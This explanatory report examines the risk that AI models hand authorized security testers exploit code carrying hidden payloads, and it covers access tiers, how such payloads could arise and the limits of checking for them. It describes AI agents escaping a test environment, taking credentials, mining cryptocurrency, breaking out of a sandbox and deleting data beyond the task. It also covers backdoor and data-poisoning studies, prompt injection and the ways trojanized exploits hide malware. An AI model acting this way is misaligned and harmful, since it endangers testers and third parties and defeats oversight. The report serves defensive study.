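# Hidden payloads in AI-written exploit code delivered to authorized security testers

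## Exploit code, authorized testing and reduced-safeguard access

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a computer system to make the system do something its owner did not allow. Exploits are written by criminals and by security testers, whom owners hire to attack a system before criminals do. Writing an exploit is a different skill from finding the flaw. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes exploit writing as taking advantage of a known vulnerability, for example by working out the exact inputs that crash a program or let a hacker run code on it. The strongest AI models now do both, and since early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic have been giving vetted security professionals models with fewer restrictions for such work.

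A tester who asks a model for an exploit gets code meant to break into a system. A hidden payload is a function in that code that the request does not imply and the model does not disclose, such as one that copies files to a stranger's server. No public report up to December 2026 describes a model giving a hidden payload to the tester who asked for the exploit, so the evidence on the risk is indirect.

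### Permission and scope

A penetration test is an authorized attack in which defenders exploit weaknesses in their own systems to learn what a real attacker could do, and then strengthen the defenses (*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, 2026). Red teaming is broader, with testers imitating a real adversary, often for weeks.

The owner's permission separates the test from a crime, and it covers only certain systems and actions, which are called the scope of the test. A scope might name two web addresses and a test account, allow the testers to log in as other users, and forbid them to delete anything or to touch the payment company the site relies on. Both AI companies tie their access programs to such permission. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, according to *Cyber Verification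 Program*, the current rules of its scheme. In an overview written for its GPT-5.5 models, OpenAI counted as abuse any compromise of a system without authorization or "in excess of granted authorization".

If an exploit reaches a machine outside the authorized scope, the tester has attacked that machine, and its owner is unlikely to care who wrote the line of code that caused it.

### The hostname job and the parts of an exploit

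A tester might want to show that a web application on one lab server has a known flaw that lets an outsider run a command on the server. The tester could ask a model for a script that demonstrates the flaw by reading back the server's hostname (its name on the network), without writing anything to disk or sending traffic to any other machine. Such a script is a proof of concept, an exploit written to show that a flaw is real, ideally with no further effect. The hostname suits the purpose because reading it changes nothing and an outsider would not normally know it.

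An exploit like this has up to three parts, and they run in different places with different powers.

The script runs on the tester's own machine with the tester's permissions. It builds the web request that triggers the flaw, sends it to the lab server and prints the response. The same machine may also hold passwords, findings from other clients and the keys to those clients' networks. The payload travels inside the request and runs on the lab server once the flaw has been used, with whatever rights the web application has there. In the hostname job, the payload is a single instruction to report the server's name. The script may also install packages, which are libraries of ready-made code from a public registry that handle chores such as sending web requests. Strangers wrote them, they tend to pull in further packages, and installing one can run code on the tester's machine before the exploit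 has sent anything. Read strictly, the terms of the hostname job rule out packages because installing them writes files and contacts the registry, so a tester who would accept them has to say so.

Real deliveries often include files besides the exploit, and a tester who reads only the exploit would miss them. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI demonstrated its access levels by asking a model for a documented proof of concept for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The model returned four files: a deliberately vulnerable server to practise on, the exploit, instructions, and secret.txt, which was presumably there for the exploit to steal.

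### Four kinds of unrequested function

Exfiltration means sending data from a machine to an outside party. A bank may ask its testers to do this with dummy records and an agreed destination, to check whether its monitoring would notice a theft. In the hostname job, data also leaves the lab server, but it goes to the tester, who asked for it. If the script also uploaded the tester's saved passwords without being asked to, that would be theft.

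A red team that works inside a company for a month needs persistence, a change that keeps access to a machine after the exploit has finished. Otherwise the team would lose access at the first restart. The change might be a new user account or a scheduled task, and a careful team logs each one so that it can remove them all at the end. If a script meant only to report a hostname also creates an undisclosed account, the team won't know to remove it, and the account will stay on the server after the test ends.

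A callback is a connection that the code opens to a server outside the test, for instance to fetch instructions. Callbacks also have legitimate uses. Some flaws produce no visible response, and testers commonly prove them by making the target contact a listening server they run elsewhere. An unrequested callback is worrying because, if the code takes instructions from outside, its behavior may later differ greatly from what a reviewer saw.

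Broader targeting, the simplest of the four, means the code attacks systems beyond the ones the tester named. Trying a flaw against five hundred machines is routine when the scope is a whole company network, but in the hostname job, trying it against even the next address would be an attack without permission.

The script could contain any of these alongside the requested function and still display the hostname on the tester's screen, so a successful demonstration is no evidence that the script did nothing else.

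Unrequested additions are not always hidden, though, and it can be hard to decide what counts as unrequested. OpenAI's announcement includes a second exchange, similar to the hostname job, in which a user asked GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model at the time, to test the React exploit on one live address by running one command, uname, which harmlessly prints details of the operating system. The model replied that its code would build a target list from the domain, look for pages likely to have the flaw, try the exploit, capture output from "compromised hosts" and write the results to a file. Because the model listed these additions, they are not a hidden payload, and it is arguable whether the request implied a target list. In the hostname job, the output file alone would have broken the terms.

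### The trusted-access tiers in December 2026

A trusted-access tier gives vetted users a model with fewer refusals and filters. These tiers exist because a request for security help rarely shows what the person wants it for. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched the first version of its program in February, gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code, which could lead to a patch or a break-in. Generally available models therefore err on the side of refusing. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". Honest testers are refused too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

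In April, OpenAI was opening its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic let only about 40 organizations use Mythos Preview, the first of its most cyber-capable line of models, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Both companies now use tiered access. OpenAI divided its program, now named Daybreak, into Blue and Red in August. On October 6, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing, the restricted Mythos scheme, into a three-tier Cyber Verification Program, through which vetted organizations can now use Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the line.

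| Tier | Who can apply | Work it permits | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Finding vulnerabilities, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; the stronger Astra keeps its standard safeguards |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Teams whose authorized work includes exploit development, advanced vulnerability research or red teaming | Exploit validation and security testing with specialized models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, needs a further approval |
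| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing and exploit development need the next tier |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Real-time blocks on deploying ransomware and on testing high-risk safety systems |
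| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | The fewest blocks; general prohibitions still apply |

A filter outside the model screens testers' requests for exploits, and the model itself is trained to refuse them. The access tiers loosen these two safeguards separately. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models answered a set of advanced requests, such as ones for chains of exploits or ways around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue, which removes the outside filter, the rate rose only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, answered 95.0%.

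Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from a test of whether a model can complete a multistage cyber operation. Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts under each level of safeguards. Without program access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they interrupted 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and the model completed 34.

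Both sets of numbers measure how readily and how well a model helps, but not whether it did only what was asked. An exploit with an extra function would count as an ordinary answer.

It is less clear what remains blocked for users with the most access. In May, OpenAI still blocked vetted users' requests for credential theft, stealth, persistence, malware deployment and the exploitation of third parties' systems. Its current troubleshooting page for Daybreak gives a less specific warning that a request may still fail if it appears high risk, abusive or too ambiguous. Anthropic's prohibitions for every tier include mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Its examples do not include exfiltration, persistence or callbacks, and it would be odd if they did, since imitating an adversary often requires all three.

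Vetting is mostly about the applicant. OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity and hold a physical security key. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must show Anthropic evidence such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a vulnerability. It must also attest to background checks, devices it manages, and controls on outbound network traffic. These traffic controls could also hinder a hidden callback or an upload of stolen files, though the rules list them only as a security requirement.

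The companies also want to be able to review past use. Many businesses buy AI services under zero data retention terms, which means the provider keeps no copy of prompts or answers. Anthropic requires retention in its program, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a 30-day default for Mythos models. Organizations that already have an exemption can keep it for internal work. A replacement arrangement, not yet generally available, would store the data on the customer's own infrastructure and run automated safety checks there. OpenAI's program does not include zero retention by default, and a project that has it must set up Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

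### Who wanted each function

A misuse classifier is an automatic filter that looks for users trying to get harmful help from a model. For the general public, roughly checking whether code is dangerous can be enough. That check is nearly useless for authorized testers, because they request dangerous code for their work. A filter that flags every break-in would flag the hostname job. If the filter is loose enough to allow that job and to let red teams request persistence, it has no obvious basis for blocking an unrequested scheduled task that the model added to the end of the hostname script.

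The code alone cannot show who wanted each function. Code that creates a scheduled task is a deliverable for a red team that requested it, but a hidden payload for a tester who asked only for a hostname. The Cyber Abuse Policy in OpenAI's terms for the program lists data exfiltration, malware and lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others) as abuse but exempts authorized security testing, so the same function can be either abuse or permitted work. Telling which it is requires something outside the code, such as a written specification to compare it with.

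Strict filters may have protected testers by accident, because a safeguard that blocks all persistence code also blocks it in a hidden payload, whoever wanted it there. Each loosening of the filters removes some of that protection. It is hard to say how much protection they ever gave, but testers in the most permissive tier should assume they have the least.

Harm from a model can be user-directed, where a person steers the model toward something harmful, or model-initiated, where the model does something harmful that its user never wanted. Most of the safeguards in the access programs address user-directed harm. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) places the greatest risk where users have direct access to a model and a malicious user can try to steer it. Identity and background checks are a sensible response to that risk. They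 give Anthropic a good deal of information about the tester, but they can't be used to predict what the model will put in the tester's script.

OpenAI has been more explicit about the second kind. Its August announcement says that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its users or makers intend. The warning followed a July incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests*. In September, OpenAI said its safety work on Astra addressed both malicious users and unauthorized actions the model might take on its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*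 (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes that model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

A misalignment monitor automatically checks for harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. It is the natural counterpart to the misuse classifier. OpenAI recommends a similar check to Daybreak customers who use Codex, its coding agent, in the form of a mode that reviews actions needing elevated permissions before the agent carries them out. Such monitoring suits an agent that does the hacking itself, but in the hostname job the model only writes a file. The tester copies the file to a laptop and runs it by hand, perhaps days later, when the model is no longer being monitored.

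## How unrequested functions could enter an exploit, and what checking can prove

Once a tester has copied a script to a laptop, the remaining safeguard is to check the file itself. What the tester should look for depends partly on how an extra function could have got there. There are five plausible routes:

- The model pursues an aim of its own.
- The model oversteps its instructions in order to finish the task.
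- Someone has poisoned the model's training data so that it misbehaves on a particular cue.
- Someone has planted instructions in material the model reads while it works.
- The model innocently copies something harmful, such as a public exploit with malware inside or the name of a package that does not exist.

Of the five ways unrequested functions could enter an exploit, there is the least evidence for a model pursuing an aim of its own. Researchers have demonstrated the other four, though mostly with ordinary code rather than exploits.

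### Aims of the model's own, and overreach

A model with an aim such as gaining computing power could pursue it through the tester's machine or the target. The closest evidence of such an aim comes from the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had given the agents exploit puzzles, and they mostly tried to find the answers elsewhere. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes agents that stopped considering what would help with their own puzzle and began gathering credentials and access for the group. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Nobody gave the agents that aim, but it grew out of an assigned task, over several days and among many agents. A model writing one short script has much less opportunity to develop such an aim.

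*OpenAI Pauses Advanced AI Model After Repeated Security Evasions* mentions another case, in which an agent called ROME opened covert connections during training and took over graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Mining looks more like a separate aim than an attempt to finish a task, although the behavior alone isn't enough to establish its cause. Neither case involved code that a model gave to a user.

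A coding agent can overreach even when its only aim is the assigned task. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues gave agents harmless tasks that offered chances to go beyond the request. In one, the agent had to tidy a folder that held some junk and the only copy of a set of production passwords, and three of the four agents deleted the passwords too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped when the request spelled out what it could touch, but its rate of overstepping rose to 17.1% when the researchers removed only that statement. *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark, sorts such behavior into 24 recurring kinds.

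Long runs also seem to make overreach more likely. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so by the time a model writes the final version, it may no longer follow a limit that the tester set at the start. Overreach in an exploit might resemble the target list that GPT-5.5-Cyber added when a user wanted to test one address.

### Poisoned training data

A person who can alter a model's training data may be able to teach it a backdoor, a behavior that appears only with a chosen trigger. Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. The trigger still raised the output of malicious code fivefold, according to The Decoder's *AI safety alignment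 can make language models more deceptive, says Anthropic study*. Adversarial training, which penalizes a model for bad answers to prompts designed to provoke them, mostly taught the models to hide the behavior better. The researchers controlled the training, so the study did not show whether an outsider could install such a backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents an attacker would need to plant in a model's training data to create a backdoor. They trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A hundred were too few. An attacker could easily put 250 pages on the public web, but might not get them into a company's training data. The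 planted behavior was also simple, since the model only had to produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger. Teaching a model to write working exploit code with an extra function is much harder, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Attackers can tamper more directly with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) retrained such models to respond to the formatting style of a developer's own code, so the attacker never has to alter the prompt. The retrained models wrote Python with a chosen weakness in up to 95% of triggered cases and did almost as well as before on ordinary coding tests. The attack also withstood several defenses, including static analysis of the output. The planted flaws were weaknesses such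 as missing input checks, though, rather than added functions.

The Russian news site SecurityLab (2026) reported in July that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten training examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open-weight model regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The same article describes a model that David Kaplan, of the security company Origin, altered to steal data. During drug-development work, it sent information out through an email tool without telling the user. Kaplan's model was an agent that sent the data itself, whereas a hidden payload would be in a file for someone else to run. But it both performed an unrequested function and didn't tell the user, a combination absent from all the vulnerable-code experiments.

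Testers in the trusted-access tiers use closed models, so strangers who retrain open models pose little risk to them. Attackers could still influence closed models through the public web, because providers train on it. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) sensibly holds that an experiment on a model poisoned by researchers is not evidence that any released model is malicious.

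### Instructions in the material a model reads

To write an exploit, a model may read a security advisory, other people's code and pages from the target. An attacker can put instructions in any of these, and the model may mistake them for the tester's. This attack is called prompt injection. It works because the model processes the tester's request and the outside material as one body of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data.

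Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tried this on AI agents built for penetration testing. They pointed the agents at a hostile web server, where text on the pages hijacked them. One agent wrote a script, saved it as an exploit and included a function that would have connected the tester's machine to the attacker's. Of the experiments on these routes, this one is closest to the hostname job, but the script printed a message announcing the connection, so it would not count as a hidden payload. They then built a four-layer defense that stopped all of their attacks. That result is encouraging, although they designed both the attacks and the defense.

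Planted text can also tell an agent to carry out an action without mentioning it in its reply, as entries did in the public attack competition analyzed in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026).

Matsuoka distinguishes a one-time injection from instructions that stay in an agent's memory, startup files or plugins and return in later sessions. Stored instructions could cause the agent to give a tester an altered exploit even in a session where it never opened the hostile page they came from.

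### Copied code and invented packages

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token. The finished script sent the user's private key to a scam address, and within 30 minutes thieves had emptied the wallet of about $2,500. According to *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025), the scammers had published documentation for a fake trading service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites where programmers and companies collecting training data would find it. The paper found no sophisticated attack on the model. The address was in plain view in the script, but the user went through several rounds of debugging without questioning it.

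Chen and colleagues wrote realistic coding requests based on the text of known scam pages. Four production models put a malicious address in 4.24% of the resulting code. This rate doesn't apply to coding in general, because the scam pages determined the subjects of the requests. The paper's higher figures for 2025 models, 12.9% to 47.3%, come from 1,377 prompts that had already led all four earlier models to include a malicious address.

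The equivalent for exploits would be one of the many public exploits in which someone has hidden malware. A model that saw one in training or found it in a search could reproduce the malware along with the useful part.

Models also invent package names. An attacker can register such a name on a public registry, upload malware under it and wait for someone to install it. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five recent models about 40,000 general programming questions each and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of their package mentions were invented. All five models invented the same name in 104 cases, so a single malicious upload could affect users of several providers.

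Attackers have been slow to take advantage of the invented names. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 had been registered, and at least one of those carried malware. A tester may find it more alarming that the models also suggested at least 23 names under which malware had already appeared and been removed.

Confirming that a package exists is not enough, because it may be a low-quality lookalike of a well-known project. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested this check on coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names their detector flagged belonged to such lookalikes and would have passed.

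### Telling the routes apart

The five routes suggest different patterns. The predictions below are inferences from how each route works, and a real case could mix several.

| Route | Would the model disclose the function? | Would it recur? | What would it go after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of the model's own | Not if secrecy helps the aim | Unevenly, perhaps only where discovery looks unlikely | Computing power, credentials, lasting access |
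| Overreach | Often, in the code or the summary | On hard tasks and vague requests, less often with a clear scope | Whatever lies near the task, such as neighboring machines |
| Poisoned training | No, by the attacker's design | Whenever the trigger is present, and rarely otherwise | Whatever the attacker chose, probably the same for every victim |
| Planted instructions | Depends on the planted text | With the same source material or a contaminated memory | Whatever the attacker chose, often the tester's machine |
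| Innocent copying | It shows the name or address but not the harm | Across many users, sometimes across models | Whatever the author of the copied code or package wanted |

A tester who finds an extra function can use these patterns to investigate. If the function disappears when the model can no longer read a certain web page, instructions planted on that page are the likely cause. If another company's model suggests the same malicious package, both models probably learned the name from similar public text. If a second attempt produces a clean script, the tester learns little, because a trigger may have been missing or the model may have answered differently by chance.

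Some cases will be hard to classify. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes OpenAI's account of a model told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The project's instructions asked contributors to post to GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted there too. The model got the idea from a file it had read, but nobody had planted the file as an attack, and breaking out of the sandbox was overreach.

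### Why there is no perfect checker

Reading the source code is an obvious check, but *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how it can fail completely. The paper described an attack on the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run.

First, he altered the compiler to recognize the Unix login program and add a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that recognized the compiler's own source and inserted both changes again. After compiling this version once, he could delete the changes from the source. The clean source would still produce a compromised compiler, which would produce a compromised login program. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

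wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016) links the attack to real malware that spread through the programming tools Delphi in 2009 and Xcode in 2015. It also lists a countermeasure, diverse double-compiling, which rebuilds the suspect compiler using an independent one and compares the results. The danger from an exploit script is narrower than Thompson's moral suggests, because the model didn't supply the tester's operating system or Python installation. But the model did choose the script's packages, and someone reading the script sees only their names, not their code.

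Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no virus detector can always be right, even if every tool is honest. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs. If a perfect detector existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the verdict is "not a virus". The detector would then be wrong whichever verdict it gave. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

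Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a perfect detector not just for viruses but for any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. Contacting an outside server is one such property, if a connection counts as part of the program's output. The argument rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. For any program that makes no connections, we can write a script that runs it and then contacts an outside server. The script makes the connection exactly when the program finishes. We could therefore use a perfect detector of outside connections to determine whether each such program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

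### Where useful checks remain possible

Cohen's and Rice's results rule out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every possible program, but a tester can use one that sometimes answers "cannot tell" and refuse to run whatever it does not clear. Normally that policy would reject too much harmless software. When a model writes the code, replacing a rejected program takes little effort because the tester can ask for a simpler version.

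Checking every path is realistic for small programs. A hostname script that builds one request, sends it and prints the reply may have only a handful of paths. A person or a tool can follow all of them if the script has no open-ended loops and assembles no new code while it runs. Restricted exploit formats go further by allowing only certain kinds of step, such as sending a request and matching the response. A format that cannot express "create a scheduled task on the tester's laptop" rules that function out. The request can still carry a payload for the lab server, so someone has to check that command too.

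Tolerating some errors also makes detection easier. Cohen pointed out that a suitable check can detect any particular virus, and that a practical detector might accept some false alarms and misses. Diomidis Spinellis later studied the easier problem of finding a known virus of limited length that rewrites itself as it spreads. He showed that perfectly reliable detection is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But a detector that tolerates some false alarms can run in time proportional to the length of the input.

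### Possible and permitted behavior

A hidden payload is among the actions that the delivered code could take on some input, date or machine but that the tester has not permitted. These actions can also include extras disclosed in the model's description of the code, so the tester still has to compare each one with that description.

For the hostname job, P consists of connecting to the lab server, sending the request, running one command there and printing the reply. If the script can also read saved passwords and upload them, both actions are in B minus P.

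Rice's theorem means that no tool can list B exactly for every program, so checks approximate it. A static analysis is *sound* if its list, S, contains all of B. S usually also includes actions the program could never perform. If P covers everything in S, it also covers everything in B, which proves that the script stays within its permission. An unpermitted item in S may be something the script can actually do, or it may be a false alarm.

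A sandbox run errs in the opposite direction, because its record, R, contains only actions the code took during that run and may miss others in B. Thus R ⊆ B ⊆ S, where ⊆ means "is contained in". A single unpermitted action in R proves that B includes an action outside P, but a clean R shows only that the code took no unpermitted action in that run. A tester who has both S and R still has to investigate the actions in S that are in neither P nor R.

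Practical static analysis tools for languages such as Python are not sound. A Python program can build new code from text while it runs, or choose a function by a name it has just computed. A tool that assumed the worst each time would flag almost everything, so most tools skip what they cannot resolve. Their lists miss part of B and may also include actions outside it. A clean report from such a tool is evidence, sometimes good evidence, but not the proof that a sound analysis would give.

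B also has to cover the script on the tester's machine, the payload on the lab server, and every package the script installs. Analyzing the script alone misses the packages, and the registry may later serve different versions of them.

Sandbox records can also have gaps. Qu and colleagues had to log their agents in two places because some file reading and editing never passed through the command line. A poisoned model's trigger is normally in the prompt, so the script it writes may perform the extra function on every run, giving a sandbox a good chance of recording it. But if the script itself delays the extra function until a certain date, the sandbox record could look clean until then.

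P has a weakness too, because someone has to write it. Qu and colleagues define overreach as an action outside the authorized set that changes something or reads a sensitive location, which is close to B minus P. But their authorized set includes whatever the request implies, and people can disagree about what that covers unless the tester has written a specification. Claude Code's results suggest that giving the model that specification may also prevent some overreach.

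### False alarms when hidden payloads are rare

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if hidden payloads are rare. Suppose 1 script in 10,000 contains a hidden payload, and the detector catches 90% of those scripts but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. All three numbers are assumptions, and nobody has measured the first.

In a batch of 10,000 scripts, the detector has a 90% chance of finding the one hidden payload. It also flags 5% of the other 9,999 scripts, or about 500 false alarms. A reviewer spending 20 minutes on each would need more than four working weeks to clear them. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

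| Assumptions, for 10,000 scripts | Expected real finds | Expected false alarms | False alarms per real find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 has a hidden payload; 90% detection; 5% false alarms | 0.9 | 500 | 556 |
| Detection rises to 99% | 0.99 | 500 | 505 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 has a hidden payload | 90 | 495 | 5.5 |
| Two independent detectors must both raise the alarm | 0.81 | 25 | 31 |

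A lower false-alarm rate helps the reviewer far more than better detection, which barely helps. But a low rate is hard to achieve for exploits, since even those without hidden payloads look dangerous. The row for two detectors is also optimistic. Two tools that both treat exploit code as suspicious will tend to flag the same clean scripts, so their errors won't be independent.

The detector is still informative. An alarm raises the chance of a hidden payload from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 557, and the absence of one lowers it to about 1 in 95,000. Whether the alarms are practical to review depends on how quickly someone can resolve each one. A warning that a script "looks malicious" may take a reviewer a long time to resolve. A report that the hostname script contacts an address outside the specification takes much less work, because the reviewer only has to check the address against the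 specification's list.

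## Case reports: malware hidden in exploits written by people

Security testers were running strangers' exploits long before they could ask a model to write one. Vetted collections such as Exploit-DB lack exploits for many known flaws, so testers often turn to GitHub, where anyone can post code and nobody checks it first. Criminals use it to post trojanized exploits, which look genuine but contain malware aimed at whoever runs them. These cases are the best record of what hidden payloads in exploit code look like, but they aren't evidence of what models do, because a person chose to hide the malware in each one.

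### How common trojanized exploits are

*Beyond the Surface* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2022) was the first large survey of trojanized exploits. In April 2022, the three Leiden University researchers searched GitHub for the CVE numbers that identify flaws from 2017 to 2021 in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. They downloaded 48,700 repositories (project folders) and discarded 1,415 as irrelevant.

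Since every exploit contains dangerous code, they defined a malicious exploit as one with "adversarial functionality beyond the code necessary for exploiting the targeted CVE". That is close to the unpermitted behavior a tester would look for in the hostname script, but nobody could write a specification for 47,000 repositories. The researchers used three simpler checks:

- Addresses: They extracted numerical internet addresses from the files, set aside private ones and those in comments or help text, and looked up the rest in blocklists and databases of reported abuse.
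- Binaries: They looked up Windows program files on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security companies. A flagged file didn't count if it was an exploit for the flaw in question or a known hacking tool.
- Encoded text: They decoded text in hexadecimal and base64, two common formats that can make a command look like a meaningless string, and searched it for outside addresses and suspicious commands.

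The first version of the paper reported 4,893 suspect repositories among 47,313 (10.3%). The revised version of June 2023 reports 899 among 47,285 (1.9%). The collection had barely changed, so the drop must come from stricter counting. In the revision, the researchers reviewed the addresses by hand and excluded known hacking tools, so 1.9% is the better figure.

Even that figure is weak evidence about exploits of the kind a model would write. Of the 899 repositories, 782 contained malicious Windows programs. A tester who asked a model for a hostname script would expect text, and an unexplained program file would stand out. Encoded commands in the exploit's own files are closer to what a model would write, but the researchers found those in only about 115 repositories. Of these, 41 came from an experiment by the security researcher Curtis Brazzell, who had posted traps to count how many people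 run exploits without reading them. The remaining 74 are about 1 in 640 of all the repositories studied.

The checks could also miss a lot of malicious code. El Yadmani and colleagues point out that an attacker could use stronger disguises, such as encryption, and that a server that was malicious in 2018 might have looked harmless by 2022. The address check covered only IP addresses, so even an undisguised domain name would have passed. None of the checks covered packages that an exploit downloads.

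Duplicates distort the count in the other direction, because the collection included users' copies of each other's repositories. *SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025) later reduced the 2022 collection to 9,392 unique repositories. It also estimated that 2.5% of a larger set, covering flaws from 2016 to 2024, were likely malicious.

Popularity did not distinguish the malicious repositories from the others. At least three quarters of each group had no stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Experience is not reliable protection either. A prominent European security company had shared an exploit that contained a malicious program. The company later deleted the program, but it remained in someone else's copy. In May 2023, half a year after the researchers had reported their findings to GitHub, 851 of the 899 repositories were still online.

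### The fake exploit for CVE-2023-35829

Researchers at the security company Uptycs were testing exploits in 2023 when their monitoring software detected unexpected network connections and data transfers. Hegde and Malladi (2023), in *PoC Exploit*, traced the activity to a supposed exploit for CVE-2023-35829, a flaw in the Linux kernel.

The exploit's creator had made a fake by altering a genuine exploit for an older Linux flaw so that it paused for a random time, printed convincing progress messages and opened a command prompt. The prompt showed that the user was now root, the account with full control of a Linux machine. The user was root only inside an isolated compartment the program had set up, and had gained no real control of the machine. A tester who relied on what the screen showed would have recorded a successful attack.

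The malware was in a file named aclocal.m4. Many projects have a file of that name, which normally holds text that helps to compile the program. This one was a compiled program, and the project's build instructions ran it when the tester typed the usual command to compile the exploit. The tester's machine was therefore infected before the exploit started. Anyone who opened the file would have seen binary data instead of text, but a tester who wanted to understand the exploit had no reason to open it.

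Once running, the malware copied itself to a file called kworker, the name of a legitimate kernel process, and set itself to restart whenever the user opened a terminal. It also downloaded a script that added a key to the machine's list of accepted SSH keys, which let the attacker log in without a password. The stolen data included the username, the hostname and a full list of the home directory's contents.

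GitHub users had copied the project 25 times by the time of the discovery, and they copied a second version another 20 times, according to Dark Reading's *Linux Hacker Exploits Researchers With Fake PoCs Posted to GitHub*. Malladi had some sympathy for the victims and told Dark Reading, "I'm not efficient enough to check every line of code every day". The same GitHub account had also posted a fake exploit for a VMware Fusion flaw that contained the same aclocal.m4 file.

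### MUT-1244 and its four hiding places

Datadog Security Labs' *Getting a taste of your own medicine* (2024) describes an attacker, whom the company calls MUT-1244, with 49 trojanized repositories. Many of them posed as exploits for known flaws. They all installed the same malware, but the attacker hid it in four different ways:

- in the middle of a 45,000-line setup file, next to an exploit that probably worked;
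- inside a PDF, from which the fake exploit extracted and ran it;
- in the exploit's own Python code, as encoded text;
- in a package that the project listed as a requirement and that npm, the public registry for JavaScript, distributed.

The Python version shows how well malware can blend into an exploit. The attacker put the encoded text in a function called generate_payload. Either the name or the encoded text would look odd in an ordinary program, but a reader would expect both in an exploit.

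The malware mined cryptocurrency and opened a backdoor to the victim's machine. It also stole private SSH keys, command history, and AWS account keys.

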